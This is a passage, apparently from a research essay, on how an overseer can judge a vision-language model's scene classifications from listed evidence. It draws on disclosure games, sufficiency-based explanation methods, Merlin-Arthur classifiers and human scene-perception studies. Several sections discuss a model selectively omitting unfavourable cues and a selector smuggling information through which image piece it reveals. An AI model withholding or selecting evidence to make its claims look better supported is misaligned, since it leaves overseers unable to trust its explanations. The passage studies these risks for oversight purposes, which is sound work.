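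The effect is far stronger when the overseer can assume that a list is complete. In the example with 20 possible cues, a complete list of four means that the other 16 are absent from the scene. Exactly four cues would be about ten million times as probable in the wrong scene as in the right one, so a list that looks like support would be nearly conclusive evidence against the claim.

Reading silence this way requires knowing what the sender could have shown. Milgrom points out that his full-disclosure result in effect assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* drops that assumption by modeling a seller whose test of the product is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller has bad news or no news. Every equilibrium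 then involves some withholding.

An overseer faces the same ambiguity when a vision-language model doesn't mention an arm. If the model mentions a visible arm only half the time, the omission lowers the probability of an operating room from 0.82 to 0.78 instead of 0.71. An overseer who doesn't know how often the model mentions visible objects like this can't calculate how much the omission should change the probability.

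The amount of evidence matters too. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a sender who can show any subset of potentially unlimited evidence, such as a trading record, and finds that the receiver remains sceptical. A photograph is more like a trading record than a product with five test results, because no one could list everything in it. Including an unfavourable item also doesn't prove that a list is complete. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models the various obstacles to disclosure as a random cost or benefit that only the sender observes, and shows that uncertainty about it can itself lead senders to reveal unfavourable news.

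People tend not to be sceptical enough about information that is left out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment using a simple sender-receiver game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers assumed the withheld information was more favourable than it was. An overseer who checks a few photographs and never learns the answers is in the same position.

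### Sufficiency as a guarantee

Bayes' rule gives a degree of support. Computer scientists who study explanations of classifiers often use a stricter standard, calling a set of features "sufficient" if it determines the classifier's output whatever the rest of the input contains.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrate the idea with a classifier for college admissions. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and who also have applied before, have a high grade average or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. "Passed the exam and applied before" is a sufficient reason for admitting him, because no change to his grades or work experience would alter the decision. A sufficient reason must also be minimal, and this one is, because dropping either item would remove the guarantee.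 "Passed the exam and has work experience" is also a sufficient reason for the same decision.

Some decisions have a very large number of sufficient reasons, and giving only one can hide another that matters more. For example, a variant of the admissions classifier also accepts a rich hometown in place of high grades. It admits Susan, who passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich town. "Passed the exam and has high grades" is a sufficient reason for her admission, but someone given only that reason would not learn that the classifier favours applicants from rich towns.

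Under this definition, the lamp, table, machine and drapes are sufficient for "operating room" only if the model gives that answer for every image containing them, including one with a dog on the table. But a good model would change its answer because of the dog. Strict sufficiency suits rules like the college's much better than scenes, where one more object can overturn a well-supported answer.

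Image classifiers' labels can also change for no good reason. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels that a classifier labelled "ladybug" when everything else was masked. Restoring a few more pixels from the same photograph (they give the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another) changed the label to a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label was "ladybug" again. Evidence that is sufficient alone may therefore become insufficient when more of the same image is visible.

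A set of pixels can be sufficient for a label even when the classifier's confidence in that label is low. For a photograph of a washbasin, a very small set of pixels was enough to produce the right label, but with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.60 for the whole image. A set that was sufficient and necessary, and that also restored the original confidence, took up 82% of the image.

Researchers weaken the strict definition in several ways to make it testable. One is to allow only limited changes to the rest of the image. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses neural network verifiers, programs that prove statements about a network's outputs, to check that a set of features guarantees the same verdict while the other features vary within a given distance of their original values. The method starts with the whole image, which is trivially sufficient, and removes features as long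 as the verifier can still prove that the remaining ones are sufficient. No more features can be removed from the final set, but it isn't necessarily the smallest sufficient set. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding the smallest one is intractable for neural networks in general. A guarantee for small changes in pixel values also doesn't cover larger changes, such as replacing a patient with a dog.

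Anchors replace the guarantee with a high probability. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor for a model f and an input x as a set of conditions A, all true of x, such that

P(f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z) ≥ τ

Here z is a randomly altered version of x, the left-hand side is the anchor's precision, and the threshold τ is 0.95. In a film review, the words "not" and "bad" are an anchor for "positive" if the model still outputs "positive" at least 95% of the time when a program replaces other words with similar ones. The search begins with no conditions, adds them one at a time and estimates the precision of each candidate from samples. Among the anchors that meet the threshold, it selects those with the greatest coverage, which is the share of altered inputs they apply to.

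The precision depends heavily on how the program alters the input. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues keep certain patches of a photograph and cover the rest with a different photograph. An anchor for "beagle" consisted of several parts of the dog, and the classifier was still more than 90% confident in "beagle" when those parts appeared under water, in the sky or on a human body. An anchor that passes with such bizarre, randomly chosen backgrounds might still fail with the ones that matter, such as photographs of other breeds. For the operating room, random backgrounds would mostly be beaches and streets, so passing with them would be little evidence of how the anchor would do with a veterinary theatre.

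Another approach is to cover up the rest of the image. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the model's confidence at or above a chosen threshold when average values replace everything else. Their procedure masks features one at a time, least important first, until none are left. It then restores them, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold. It sets that subset aside and repeats the search on the remaining features until they no longer support the decision. In one beer review, they found three separate groups of words, each enough for the model to predict a good score for aroma. A model could similarly have two or three separate grounds for "operating room", and a list might name only one.

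### Sufficient for the model, sufficient for the truth

All of these definitions are about the model's verdict, but the overseer wants to know about the room. An anchor's precision concerns P(model outputs s | cues), while the overseer needs P(scene is s | cues).

Objects can guarantee a model's verdict without guaranteeing that it is correct. In the stipulated example, a model might contain the table of likelihoods, check only for the four original cues and output the most probable scene. It would output "operating room" whenever all four were present, whatever else was in the image. The cues' precision as an anchor would be 100%, but the verdict would be right only 82% of the time. An object can also reliably indicate the scene without determining the model's verdict. In the invented set of photographs with chairs and toilets, every room with a toilet was a bathroom, but a model that depended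 on white tiles might give a wood-panelled bathroom some other label.

In a follow-up, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) showed that a fragment can be sufficient for a classifier and meaningless to people. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as ships and birds. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed when they were given only the 5% of each picture's pixels chosen by the masking procedure. One was 92.5% accurate on both whole pictures and fragments. Four people given fragments of this size were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

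To test whether the classifiers were overconfident about noise, Carter and colleagues trained new classifiers on only the fragments. These did about as well on fragments of unseen pictures as ordinary classifiers did on whole pictures, so the fragments carried real statistical information about the class, at least within that collection. But a fragment that was enough for one classifier was usually not enough for another. One network classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, while three others, including a second copy of the same design, classified them with between 26% and 29% accuracy.

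The results for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, bear more directly on scenes. On average, 9% of a photograph's pixels were enough for a classifier to be at least 90% confident. These pixels tended to lie near the borders, away from the labeled object. For "pizza" they were mostly the edge of the plate and the table behind it, and for "traffic light" they included sky. The same paper mentions a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which doctors place beside a mole when they already suspect cancer. A ruler was evidence of cancer in the hospital's photographs, but one beside a harmless mole would be just as sufficient for the classifier to label it cancer.

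These were classifiers with a fixed set of labels, not vision-language models that generate explanations in words. But the difference between the two kinds of sufficiency applies to any model, and a list of sensible object names can make it harder to notice.

Measuring explanations against the truth brings back the problem of selection. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) defines precision as the probability that an image containing a given feature belongs to the true class, which is the quantity the overseer needs. It describes a selector, Merlin, which receives an image and sends one piece of it to a classifier, Arthur, which must name the class. Every image shows either a boat or an island, and sea and sky are equally common in both. If Merlin sends sea whenever there is a boat and sky whenever there is an island, Arthur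 can learn to be right every time. The sea is really in the picture, but it is no evidence of a boat, because Arthur's information comes entirely from which piece Merlin chose to send.

The remedy is a hostile selector, Morgana, who also sends real pieces of the image but tries to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent a piece and may answer "Don't know!". Morgana can send sky from a picture of a boat, so Arthur has to stop treating sky as a sign of an island. Merlin then has to find pieces that only one class contains. Together, Arthur's rate of correct answers with Merlin and his rate of avoiding wrong answers with Morgana set a lower limit on how informative Merlin's pieces are.

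Dependence between features loosens that limit. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a set of 14 pictures in two classes. One class has six pictures of a single fish, each a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other has six pictures of a single fruit and one picture of all six fish. Arthur can take any fish as proof of the first class and any fruit as proof of the second. This rule works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only in the other two. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 0.5, no better than chance.

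## What do layout and texture tell a viewer that a list of objects omits?

Lists of cue objects, anchors and masked fragments keep only selected pieces of an image, so they can miss evidence about the scene that doesn't belong to any one piece. For example, a photograph taken along an empty motorway has a wide view, a visible horizon and edges that converge in the distance, none of which is an object that a model could put a box around.

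Researchers have studied two kinds of evidence that a bag of objects omits, global properties and ensemble texture. A global property, such as openness or depth, describes the whole image rather than any object in it. Ensemble texture is the pattern of edge orientations and levels of detail across the areas of an image, with no object identified. Adding bounding boxes to the bag of objects gives only the objects' rough positions.

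### The spatial envelope

In *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, Oliva and Torralba (2001) presented the best-known program for categorising scenes without finding any objects. They treated a scene as a single thing with its own shape, which they called its spatial envelope.

To choose the properties that describe this shape, they asked 17 people to sort 81 pictures by overall look or structure, first into two groups, then four, then eight. The instructions ruled out sorting by objects or by kinds of scene. At some stage, 83% of the people used openness and 77% used naturalness, while only 29% used symmetry. Oliva and Torralba settled on five properties:

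- Naturalness is low when straight vertical and horizontal edges dominate, and high when the scene has textured areas and undulating outlines.
- Openness is high when there is a visible horizon and little to block the view, as on a coast, and low in a forest.
- Roughness depends mainly on the size of the scene's elements and rises with its complexity.
- Expansion is the degree to which parallel lines converge. It is high for a long street and low for a building seen face-on.
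- Ruggedness is the degree to which the ground departs from a flat horizon, as in mountains.

The program estimates these properties from the image in several steps.

1. It applies a set of filters. Each filter gives a large value wherever the image has edges of one orientation and one scale, such as fine vertical lines.
2. It divides the image into a coarse grid and averages each filter's values within each cell. With six orientations, four scales and a grid of four by four, this gives 384 numbers.
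3. It compresses these numbers into a few dozen, keeping the combinations that vary most from one photograph to another.
4. It estimates each property as a weighted sum of the compressed numbers.
5. It compares the estimates with those for photographs of known categories. Scenes of the same kind tend to have similar values, so a new photograph probably belongs with its nearest neighbours.

The fourth step uses the formula

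ŝ = d₀ + d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + … + dₙwₙ

where ŝ is the estimated property, such as openness, the w's are the compressed numbers and the d's are weights. To learn the weights for openness, Oliva and Torralba arranged 500 photographs from least to most open and found the weights that best reproduced this order. The weights for naturalness are fairly easy to interpret. Medium and fine edges that run vertically or horizontally count against it, and diagonal edges at almost any scale count in its favour.

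The original program measured images with a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into wave patterns, and used an eight-by-eight grid of overlapping windows. According to *Category systems for real-world scenes* (Anderson, Graf and colleagues, 2021), later versions use the filters directly, usually with a four-by-four grid. With either grid, the program can detect a lot of fine vertical detail at the top left, but not whether it comes from a building's windows or tree trunks.

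The program correctly classified 93.5% of about 5,000 photographs it had not been trained on as natural or man-made. All the photographs in the collection showed outdoor places. Properties that distinguish a coast from a forest may do little to distinguish a bedroom from a living room, because neither room has a horizon and both have flat floors.

### Do people use global properties?

A program can categorise scenes in a way that people don't. In *Natural Scene Categorization from Conjunctions of Ecological Global Properties* (2006), Michelle Greene, who later built the collection of labelled photographs, and Oliva studied whether people's judgements follow global properties. They used 200 photographs of eight kinds of landscape: desert, field, forest, lake, mountain, ocean, river and waterfall. Of the seven properties they chose, openness, expansion and depth describe the space. The other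 four were temperature, movement, how easily a person could walk through the scene and how well a person could hide there.

First, 55 people ranked the photographs on these properties, with ten people for each property. Their rankings largely agreed, with correlations from 0.6 for movement to 0.83 for openness.

Then 32 other people saw photographs for 30 milliseconds each, followed by a mask, and said whether each one belonged to a named category. Greene and Oliva controlled which photographs from outside the category appeared. If people recognise forests partly by how enclosed they are, they should mistake other enclosed scenes for forests more often than open ones. These false alarms did follow the predicted pattern, but only moderately, with a correlation of 0.47 between their rate and how distinctive the property was for the category.

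Finally, they built a model that received only the seven rankings. It learned the average and spread of each property for each category, then assigned a new photograph to the category that made its seven values most probable. It was correct about 74% of the time. Categories that were easy for the model also tended to be easy for people, with a correlation of 0.90. When the model made a mistake, such as calling an ocean a lake, people made the same mistake for 69% of the images, compared with 12.5% by chance. Removing any one property lowered accuracy to about 67%.

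In the fuller study, *Recognition of natural scenes from global properties* (Greene and Oliva, 2009), a classifier that used only global properties was indistinguishable from people in its accuracy and false alarms. Two models that used information about the objects in the scenes matched the pattern of people's performance less well. This is good evidence that people don't categorize landscapes by listing the objects in them.

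The rankings, however, make the evidence weaker than it looks. In the 2006 study, the people who ranked the photographs had unlimited time and could enlarge them, so they knew they were looking at a desert when they ranked it as hot. Some information about the category may therefore have entered the model through the rankings. This is a bigger worry for temperature than for openness, which the 2001 program could estimate from the image alone. Global properties also have an advantage with landscapes, which contain far fewer distinct objects than most rooms do.

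### The same parts in a different arrangement

Irving Biederman tested the effect of arrangement in *Perceiving Real-World Scenes* (1972). He cut photographs into sections and rearranged them, so each jumbled picture kept the original's contents but changed their layout. Viewers saw a jumbled or intact picture very briefly and had to identify the object at a marked position. They were less accurate with the jumbled pictures, even when they knew in advance where to look and what the possible objects were.

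A list of objects would be nearly the same for both versions, so an overseer who received one could not tell which picture it described. But the experiment measured how well people recognised an object, so it is only indirect evidence about how they categorise a scene. Cutting up a photograph also slices through some objects and creates new edges, which might hinder recognition for reasons unrelated to layout.

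Layout can also make people confidently wrong. Oliva and Torralba (2006), in *Building the Gist of a Scene*, show a blurred picture that viewers consistently describe as a street with cars, buildings and sky. In the sharp version, the buildings are furniture that the researchers inserted where the sides of the street would be. The blurred picture has the layout of a street, and viewers interpret the indistinct shapes to fit it. An accurate list containing "cabinet" would correct this impression.

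The same paper describes hybrid pictures, which combine the coarse, blurred parts of one scene with the fine outlines of another. When a hybrid of a street and a beach appeared for 30 milliseconds, viewers categorised it by the coarse scene. At 150 milliseconds, they categorised it by the fine one, without noticing that there were two. Oliva and Torralba warn against concluding that people always process the coarse parts first, because in other experiments, the task affected which level of detail people used.

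### Scenes reduced to texture

In *Global Ensemble Texture Representations are Critical to Rapid Scene Perception*, Brady, Shafer-Skelton and Alvarez (2017) ran three experiments to test whether people use ensemble texture to recognise scenes.

The first study compared the abilities of 50 people. In one task, they saw a grid of 64 small striped patches, with mostly vertical stripes in one half and mostly horizontal stripes in the other. The grid disappeared and came back, sometimes with every patch rotated by 45 degrees. Some rotations kept the overall pattern and others reversed it. People were much better at noticing the ones that reversed it. In another task, they named an object shown for 84 milliseconds on a background that fitted it, such as a priest in a church, or one that didn't, such as a priest on a football field. They named 79.4% of the objects on fitting backgrounds and 72.1%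 on the others. Any benefit from the fitting background must come from recognising something about the scene.

The people who benefited most from changes in the overall pattern of stripes also benefited most from backgrounds that fit (correlation 0.46). Skill at judging the average orientation of four patches, which doesn't depend on where the patches are, did not correlate significantly with either benefit. Brady and colleagues concluded that scene recognition draws on the ability to perceive patterns of orientation across space. The link is less secure than 0.46 suggests, because the correlation fell to 0.28 when they calculated the background benefit by simple subtraction.

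In the second experiment, the researchers turned scenes into textures. They divided each photograph into a six-by-six grid and measured four levels of detail at six orientations in each cell, which made 864 numbers. A program then adjusted random noise until it had the same measurements. The result looks like patches of streaks and smudges. Thirty people tried to name the kind of scene each texture came from, and even with lenient marking they were right only 3.4% of the time. Scoring their answers against the wrong pictures gave about the same result, so they were guessing.

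In the main task, people saw one of these unrecognisable textures for half a second, then an object for a tenth of a second, and named the object. They still did slightly better when the texture came from a scene that fitted the object. The third experiment repeated the procedure with a related object in place of the scene, such as a cooking pot before a chef.

| What appeared before the object | Correct when it fitted | Correct when it didn't fit |
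|---|---|---|
| Intact scene | 82.4% | 72.7% |
| Texture made from a scene | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| Intact related object | 82.9% | 73.7% |
| Texture made from a related object | 77.2% | 77.2% |

Intact scenes and intact objects helped about equally. Turning them into textures reduced the benefit of scenes to 2.9 points and removed the benefit of objects, even though the object-texture test had the most participants (150). Brady and colleagues therefore argue that ensemble texture can activate mental representations of scenes but not of objects.

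This supports a limited role for texture. A scene's texture gave less than a third of the benefit that the scene itself gave, and nobody could name the scenes. A texture might suggest a wide outdoor space, though not a beach in particular, and so make a surfer a little easier to recognise than a priest. The experiments test what texture can do by itself. None of them removes the texture from a scene to find out whether people need it, so they don't show that texture is "critical", as the paper's title claims.

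### Texture without location

Brady's textures kept the rough location of the streaks and smudges. A more extreme proposal is that people can recognise a scene from the total amount of each orientation and level of detail, wherever these occur in the picture. Beaches have strong horizontal edges and city streets strong vertical ones, so the totals contain information about the scene's category.

Loschky, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *The Importance of Information Localization in Scene Gist Recognition*, tested this with 300 greyscale photographs of ten kinds of scene, including beaches, forests, markets, streets and home interiors. They scrambled the positions of the wave patterns that make up each photograph while keeping the strength of each pattern. Full scrambling turns a photograph into something like cloud or smoke. Each of 96 students saw photographs with one of six degrees of scrambling,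 for 12 to 200 milliseconds, and then judged whether a label such as "beach" was correct.

The students were right 95% of the time with intact photographs. At the two highest degrees of scrambling they were at chance (50%), and longer viewing did not help. A later experiment used scrambled pictures as masks after a briefly shown scene. A mask with the same totals as the scene was as disruptive as one made from a different kind of scene, so the totals seemed to play no part in recognition.

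Without location, the spatial envelope program did far better than people. Loschky and colleagues quote its accuracy on natural and urban scenes as 92% with the coarse grid and 86% with only the totals. A program can therefore identify most outdoor scenes from the totals, but people apparently can't. This difference matters to an overseer because a model's judgement could depend on a statistical pattern that no human viewer would recognise as evidence.

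Some evidence points the other way. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, describe an earlier experiment in which people categorised a scene 15 to 18 milliseconds faster after seeing a scrambled scene, the same gain as after seeing an intact one. As in Brady's result, the picture had a small effect on a later response although people could not say what it showed.

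The results from scrambling count against texture without location, but they support layout. If people need to know where the horizontal edges are, then the arrangement of the scene helps them recognise it. Loschky, Ringer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing rapid scene categorization of aerial and terrestrial views*, found further support for this when they compared ordinary photographs with views from above. Rotating an ordinary photograph made its scene harder to categorise, but rotating an aerial view did not. The researchers also made textures that kept a picture's repeated patterns but not its arrangement. People categorised textures from ground-level photographs at chance, but did better than chance with textures from aerial views if they had enough time. Layout therefore matters most for scenes photographed from the ground, with the sky or ceiling at the top, and texture matters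 more for satellite and drone pictures.

The name of an object also usually omits its colour. In experiments reviewed by Oliva and Torralba (2006), changing the colours of a picture made forests and coasts harder to recognise but had no such effect on some urban scenes, which don't have typical colours. People could identify most scenes from very blurred colour pictures, but needed twice the resolution to do as well in greyscale. The review also describes a woman with severe visual agnosia who could not recognise objects by their shape but could still identify pictures of scenes from their colour and texture.

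### One object against a whole texture

Sandro Wiesmann and Melissa Võ, whose experiments with cut-out objects showed how much a single object can reveal, have raised two objections to explanations based on global information. Layout separates a beach from a forest, but it may not separate an office from a bedroom, because indoor rooms share layouts. People also categorise texturized images far worse than intact ones, so texture can't account for most of what they get from a glance.

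In *Interplay of Object and Global Scene Information During Scene Categorization*, Wiesmann and Võ compared objects and texture directly. They reduced photographs either to one object or to a texture and asked people to choose among 16 categories. On average, the single object was more useful. Even showing the object in full detail on top of the scene's texture did not explain how well people categorise whole scenes at a glance. The other objects and a sharper layout are the obvious candidates for what was missing.

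In a second experiment, the object came from one kind of scene and the texture from another, and people had to choose between the two categories. They chose the object's category slightly more often. This preference shrank when they had more time before a mask appeared, so texture gained influence. Theories that people grasp the whole scene before its details predict the opposite.

An average over 16 categories can hide large differences between them, and the result depends on which object the researchers choose to represent a scene. But the result refutes a strong version of the spatial envelope theory, in which objects add little to a rapid judgement.

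### A blurred whole and a few sharp details

A recent experiment shows people more natural pictures than these textures. In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) built an image generator called MetamerGen. It receives a blurred version of a whole photograph, similar to what a person sees in peripheral vision, and detailed information from the few places where a viewer's eyes stopped. It then produces a complete, sharp picture consistent with both. In this study, a metamer is a generated picture that the viewer takes for the original.

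Forty-five people looked at photographs while a camera tracked their eyes, and each photograph disappeared after between one and ten fixations. Five seconds later, they saw either the original or a generated picture for 200 milliseconds and judged whether it was the same. They accepted as the original 29.4% of the pictures generated from their own fixations and 27.7% of those generated from random locations. The difference was not significant, so the choice of details given to the generator made little difference.

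Another ten people took part in a version that removed one source of information at a time.

| What the generator received | Judged the same as the original |
|---|---|
| Blurred whole and sharp details | 54.5% |
| Blurred whole only | 45.8% |
| Sharp details only | 8.4% |

When the generator was given only the details, its image was correct at the fixated places but made up everywhere else, and viewers usually noticed. An overseer who has only a list of grounded crops is in much the same position. Every crop may be accurate, and the room the overseer imagines around them may still look quite unlike the one in the photograph.

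The difference between 45.8% and 8.4% doesn't measure the value of layout alone, because the blurred pictures also contained recognisable objects. Blurring reduced each picture to a quarter of its resolution, about 112 by 112 pixels, but *Beyond minutiae* notes that people can categorise natural scenes at only 32 by 32. The test was also whether two pictures looked the same, which is stricter than whether they show the same kind of place. A generated picture of a kitchen would fail if it had the wrong cupboards.

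Raina and colleagues also examined which features predicted that viewers would accept a picture. Similarity to the original in depth throughout the scene helped, and similarity in meaning helped most. Viewers accepted more of the pictures whose fine texture was stronger than the original's. But together the selected features explained only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The photographs contained no people or printed text, because the generator draws these badly, so the results may not extend to pictures of crowds with banners.

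### Do vision-language models use layout?

These experiments all tested people. A vision-language model can use whatever information its vision encoder preserves, and a correct answer doesn't reveal which information it used. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) makes this point about ordinary tests of such models. A model can identify a scene from one telling object, so a high score on photographs doesn't prove that it perceives the whole scene.

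One test is designed so that it can't be answered from any small part of a picture. It shows computer-generated patterns that resemble mazes and asks about their topology, such as whether the lines are all connected and how many holes they enclose. The question has five options, but only three are ever correct. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time among all five options and 33.3% of the time among those three.

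Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 12% and 33.3% on the easiest level. Within each company's models, those better at reasoning tended to do worse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models are profoundly unable to perceive global features.

That conclusion is too broad for scenes. A viewer must follow a maze's lines precisely to tell whether it is connected, but needs only a rough idea of where the edges are to recognise that a coast is open. The spatial envelope program would almost certainly fail the maze test too, because averaging over a coarse grid erases the small gaps that determine whether lines connect. Yet it identifies most outdoor scenes correctly. The models tested are also more than a year old, and several generations have followed them. Even so, the test gives an overseer a reason not to assume that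 a model perceives a whole image as a person would.

### Which claims depend on layout, and which on objects?

How much layout matters depends on what a claim has to rule out. Anderson and colleagues review evidence that layout is most useful for broad distinctions, such as natural versus man-made, and that objects become more useful for narrow ones. People are faster at telling natural scenes from man-made ones than indoor scenes from outdoor ones, as the spatial envelope model predicts. With 311 narrow categories, what people can do in a place predicted their judgements better than simple image statistics did. What people can do in a place depends partly on its objects, such as a stove for cooking.

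Claims about outdoor scenes depend most on layout and texture. "This is a coast" is a claim about a wide, flat space with a horizon, which the list "sand, water, sky" conveys poorly because the same words could describe a lake shore or a flooded quarry. A short list may look like weak support for a claim about an outdoor scene even when a viewer of the photograph has no doubt.

Most claims about rooms depend more on objects than on layout. An operating room, a veterinary theatre and a simulation suite can all be enclosed, man-made spaces of similar size with a table under a lamp. Their layout immediately rules out a beach or a street but does little to distinguish the three rooms from each other. Telling them apart takes a cue such as a human patient. Adding each object's quadrant did not improve Greene's classifier, which fits this view, though quadrants are a crude measure of layout.

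Even for a room, the list omits evidence that a sighted viewer would use. A list of a lamp, a table and a machine could describe a warehouse or an operating room, but a viewer would recognize the warehouse by its high ceiling and rows of shelving. An overseer can recover some of this evidence by also asking about the whole image, such as whether the space is enclosed, how deep it is, whether there is a horizon and how cluttered it looks. People agreed well when they ranked landscapes for openness, so at least some global properties are definite enough for a second model to check without being told the claimed category. Ensemble texture is harder to pass on, because an overseer could receive all 864 of Brady's numbers and still have no idea what kind of scene they came from, just as the people who saw the textures had none.

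## Can a whole-image judgement be right when no part of the image shows why?

People have words for global properties such as openness, but some whole-image judgements are harder to support. These judgements are right more often than chance, but the person or model making them can't point to any evidence. The best-documented example comes from mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. Radiologists report that some mammograms look bad to them before they have found anything wrong. Researchers call this impression the gist of abnormality, by analogy with scene gist.

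### Half a second with a mammogram

Karla Evans, a psychologist at the University of York, and her colleagues tested this impression in 2013. As *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes, radiologists and novices saw mammograms of both breasts for between 250 milliseconds and two seconds, then judged whether they were abnormal. The usual score for such a task is sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

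The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that a viewer calls abnormal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that the viewer calls abnormal. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A viewer who calls 69% of the abnormal images and 31% of the normal ones abnormal has a d′ of 1.

The radiologists scored about 0.7 at 250 milliseconds and about 1 at two seconds, while the novices were at chance. When radiologists saw the images for half a second and then had to click where the abnormality had been on a blank outline, their clicks were no better than random.

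Perhaps they had glimpsed the tumour and lost track of its position. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four more experiments on the source of the signal, with 49 specialists in breast imaging. The cancers were subtle masses or distortions, 18 millimetres across on average, and every image appeared for half a second. The percentages below are rates of correct answers calculated from d′, assuming equal numbers of normal and abnormal images and no bias towards either answer.

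| What radiologists saw | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One breast, with cancer | 1.16 | 72% |
| One breast, opposite the cancer | 0.59 | 62% |
| Both breasts, unaltered | 1.06 | 70% |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 | 69% |
| Both breasts, coarse detail only | 0.26 | 55% |
| Small patch without the cancer | 0.33–0.40 | 57–58% |

Radiologists still couldn't locate the cancers. In the condition where they did best, 21% of their clicks landed on the abnormality, and random clicks would have hit it 18% of the time. Their clicks were no more accurate when they were more confident that an image was abnormal.

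The result for the opposite breast matters most here because that breast had no visible abnormality, yet radiologists could distinguish it from the breasts of women without cancer. An image that contains a tumour does have a part that shows why the judgement is right, even if nobody can find it in half a second. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) found a similar effect in earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer. More time doesn't seem to reveal the evidence. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, removing the time limit made no dramatic difference to how well radiologists detected the signal.

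Evans and colleagues considered two candidates for the cue. The first, a mismatch between the breasts, can't be necessary, because radiologists succeeded when they saw only one breast. The second, dense breast tissue, is a known risk factor, but other radiologists' ratings of density hardly correlated with the ratings of abnormality (0.06 at most). Density could still be the cue in the opposite breast, where density ratings alone would have done about as well as the radiologists did.

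The signal seems to be spread widely through the fine detail, somewhat like ensemble texture in ordinary scenes. Each patch covered about an eighth of a breast. If eight patches without cancer gave independent evidence, their combined d′ would be √8 times that of one patch, or 0.93 to 1.13. The d′ for the whole opposite breast was only 0.59, so either the patches contain much of the same evidence or viewers can't use all of it at once.

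### Teaching a cue that nobody can name

People might learn an unknown cue from feedback, even though no teacher can describe it to them. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, trained 15 people with no medical background. Over nine sessions, each person judged about 6,500 mammograms and learned after each answer only whether the image was normal or abnormal. Some abnormal images showed cancers, while others showed the breast opposite one with cancer, or a breast one to six years before a cancer became visible.

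Average d′ on a separate set of test images rose from 0.27 before training to 0.38 after, which was not statistically significant, and fell back to 0.26 seven to ten days later. Nine people whose scores had risen over the training sessions improved significantly on the test. On images with no visible cancer they reached 0.57, close to the radiologists' 0.59 for the opposite breast. But they were already above chance on such images before training, so the training can explain only part of that score. Choosing people because they improved can also produce a false gain, although the researchers found none when they applied the same selection to simulated people who answered at random.

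This is modest evidence that some people can learn the gist from feedback alone, and that they lose it without practice. Raat and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fits this, that radiologists' skill at the task correlates with how many cases they read in a year and not with their years of experience. They also cite a study suggesting that radiologists can sometimes tell roughly where a single mass is after a glimpse, so the failure to locate cancers may not be total.

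### Networks that predict race from X-rays

Some neural networks make accurate whole-image judgements that human experts can't. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on medical images to predict patients' self-reported race, which they define as a social, political and legal category. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from such images.

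The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the evidence by damaging the chest X-rays. The results for ninths of the image come from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the study.

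| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Brightest pixels dimmed, to hide bone density | about 0.95 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions highlighted by a heatmap covered | 0.67 or more |
| Any one ninth of the image removed | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | 0.60–0.88 |

Networks trained on X-rays with the coarse structure filtered out still did well, even when radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays.

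Other facts about the patients could not account for the result either. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave at most 0.65. Disease may contribute more than that, however, because AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained a network on a dataset with an equal distribution of diseases.

### Has anyone found the cue since?

Later researchers have found parts of it. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded all the structure in 298,827 chest X-rays and kept only the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey. A program could still predict race from these percentages with an AUC of 0.77.

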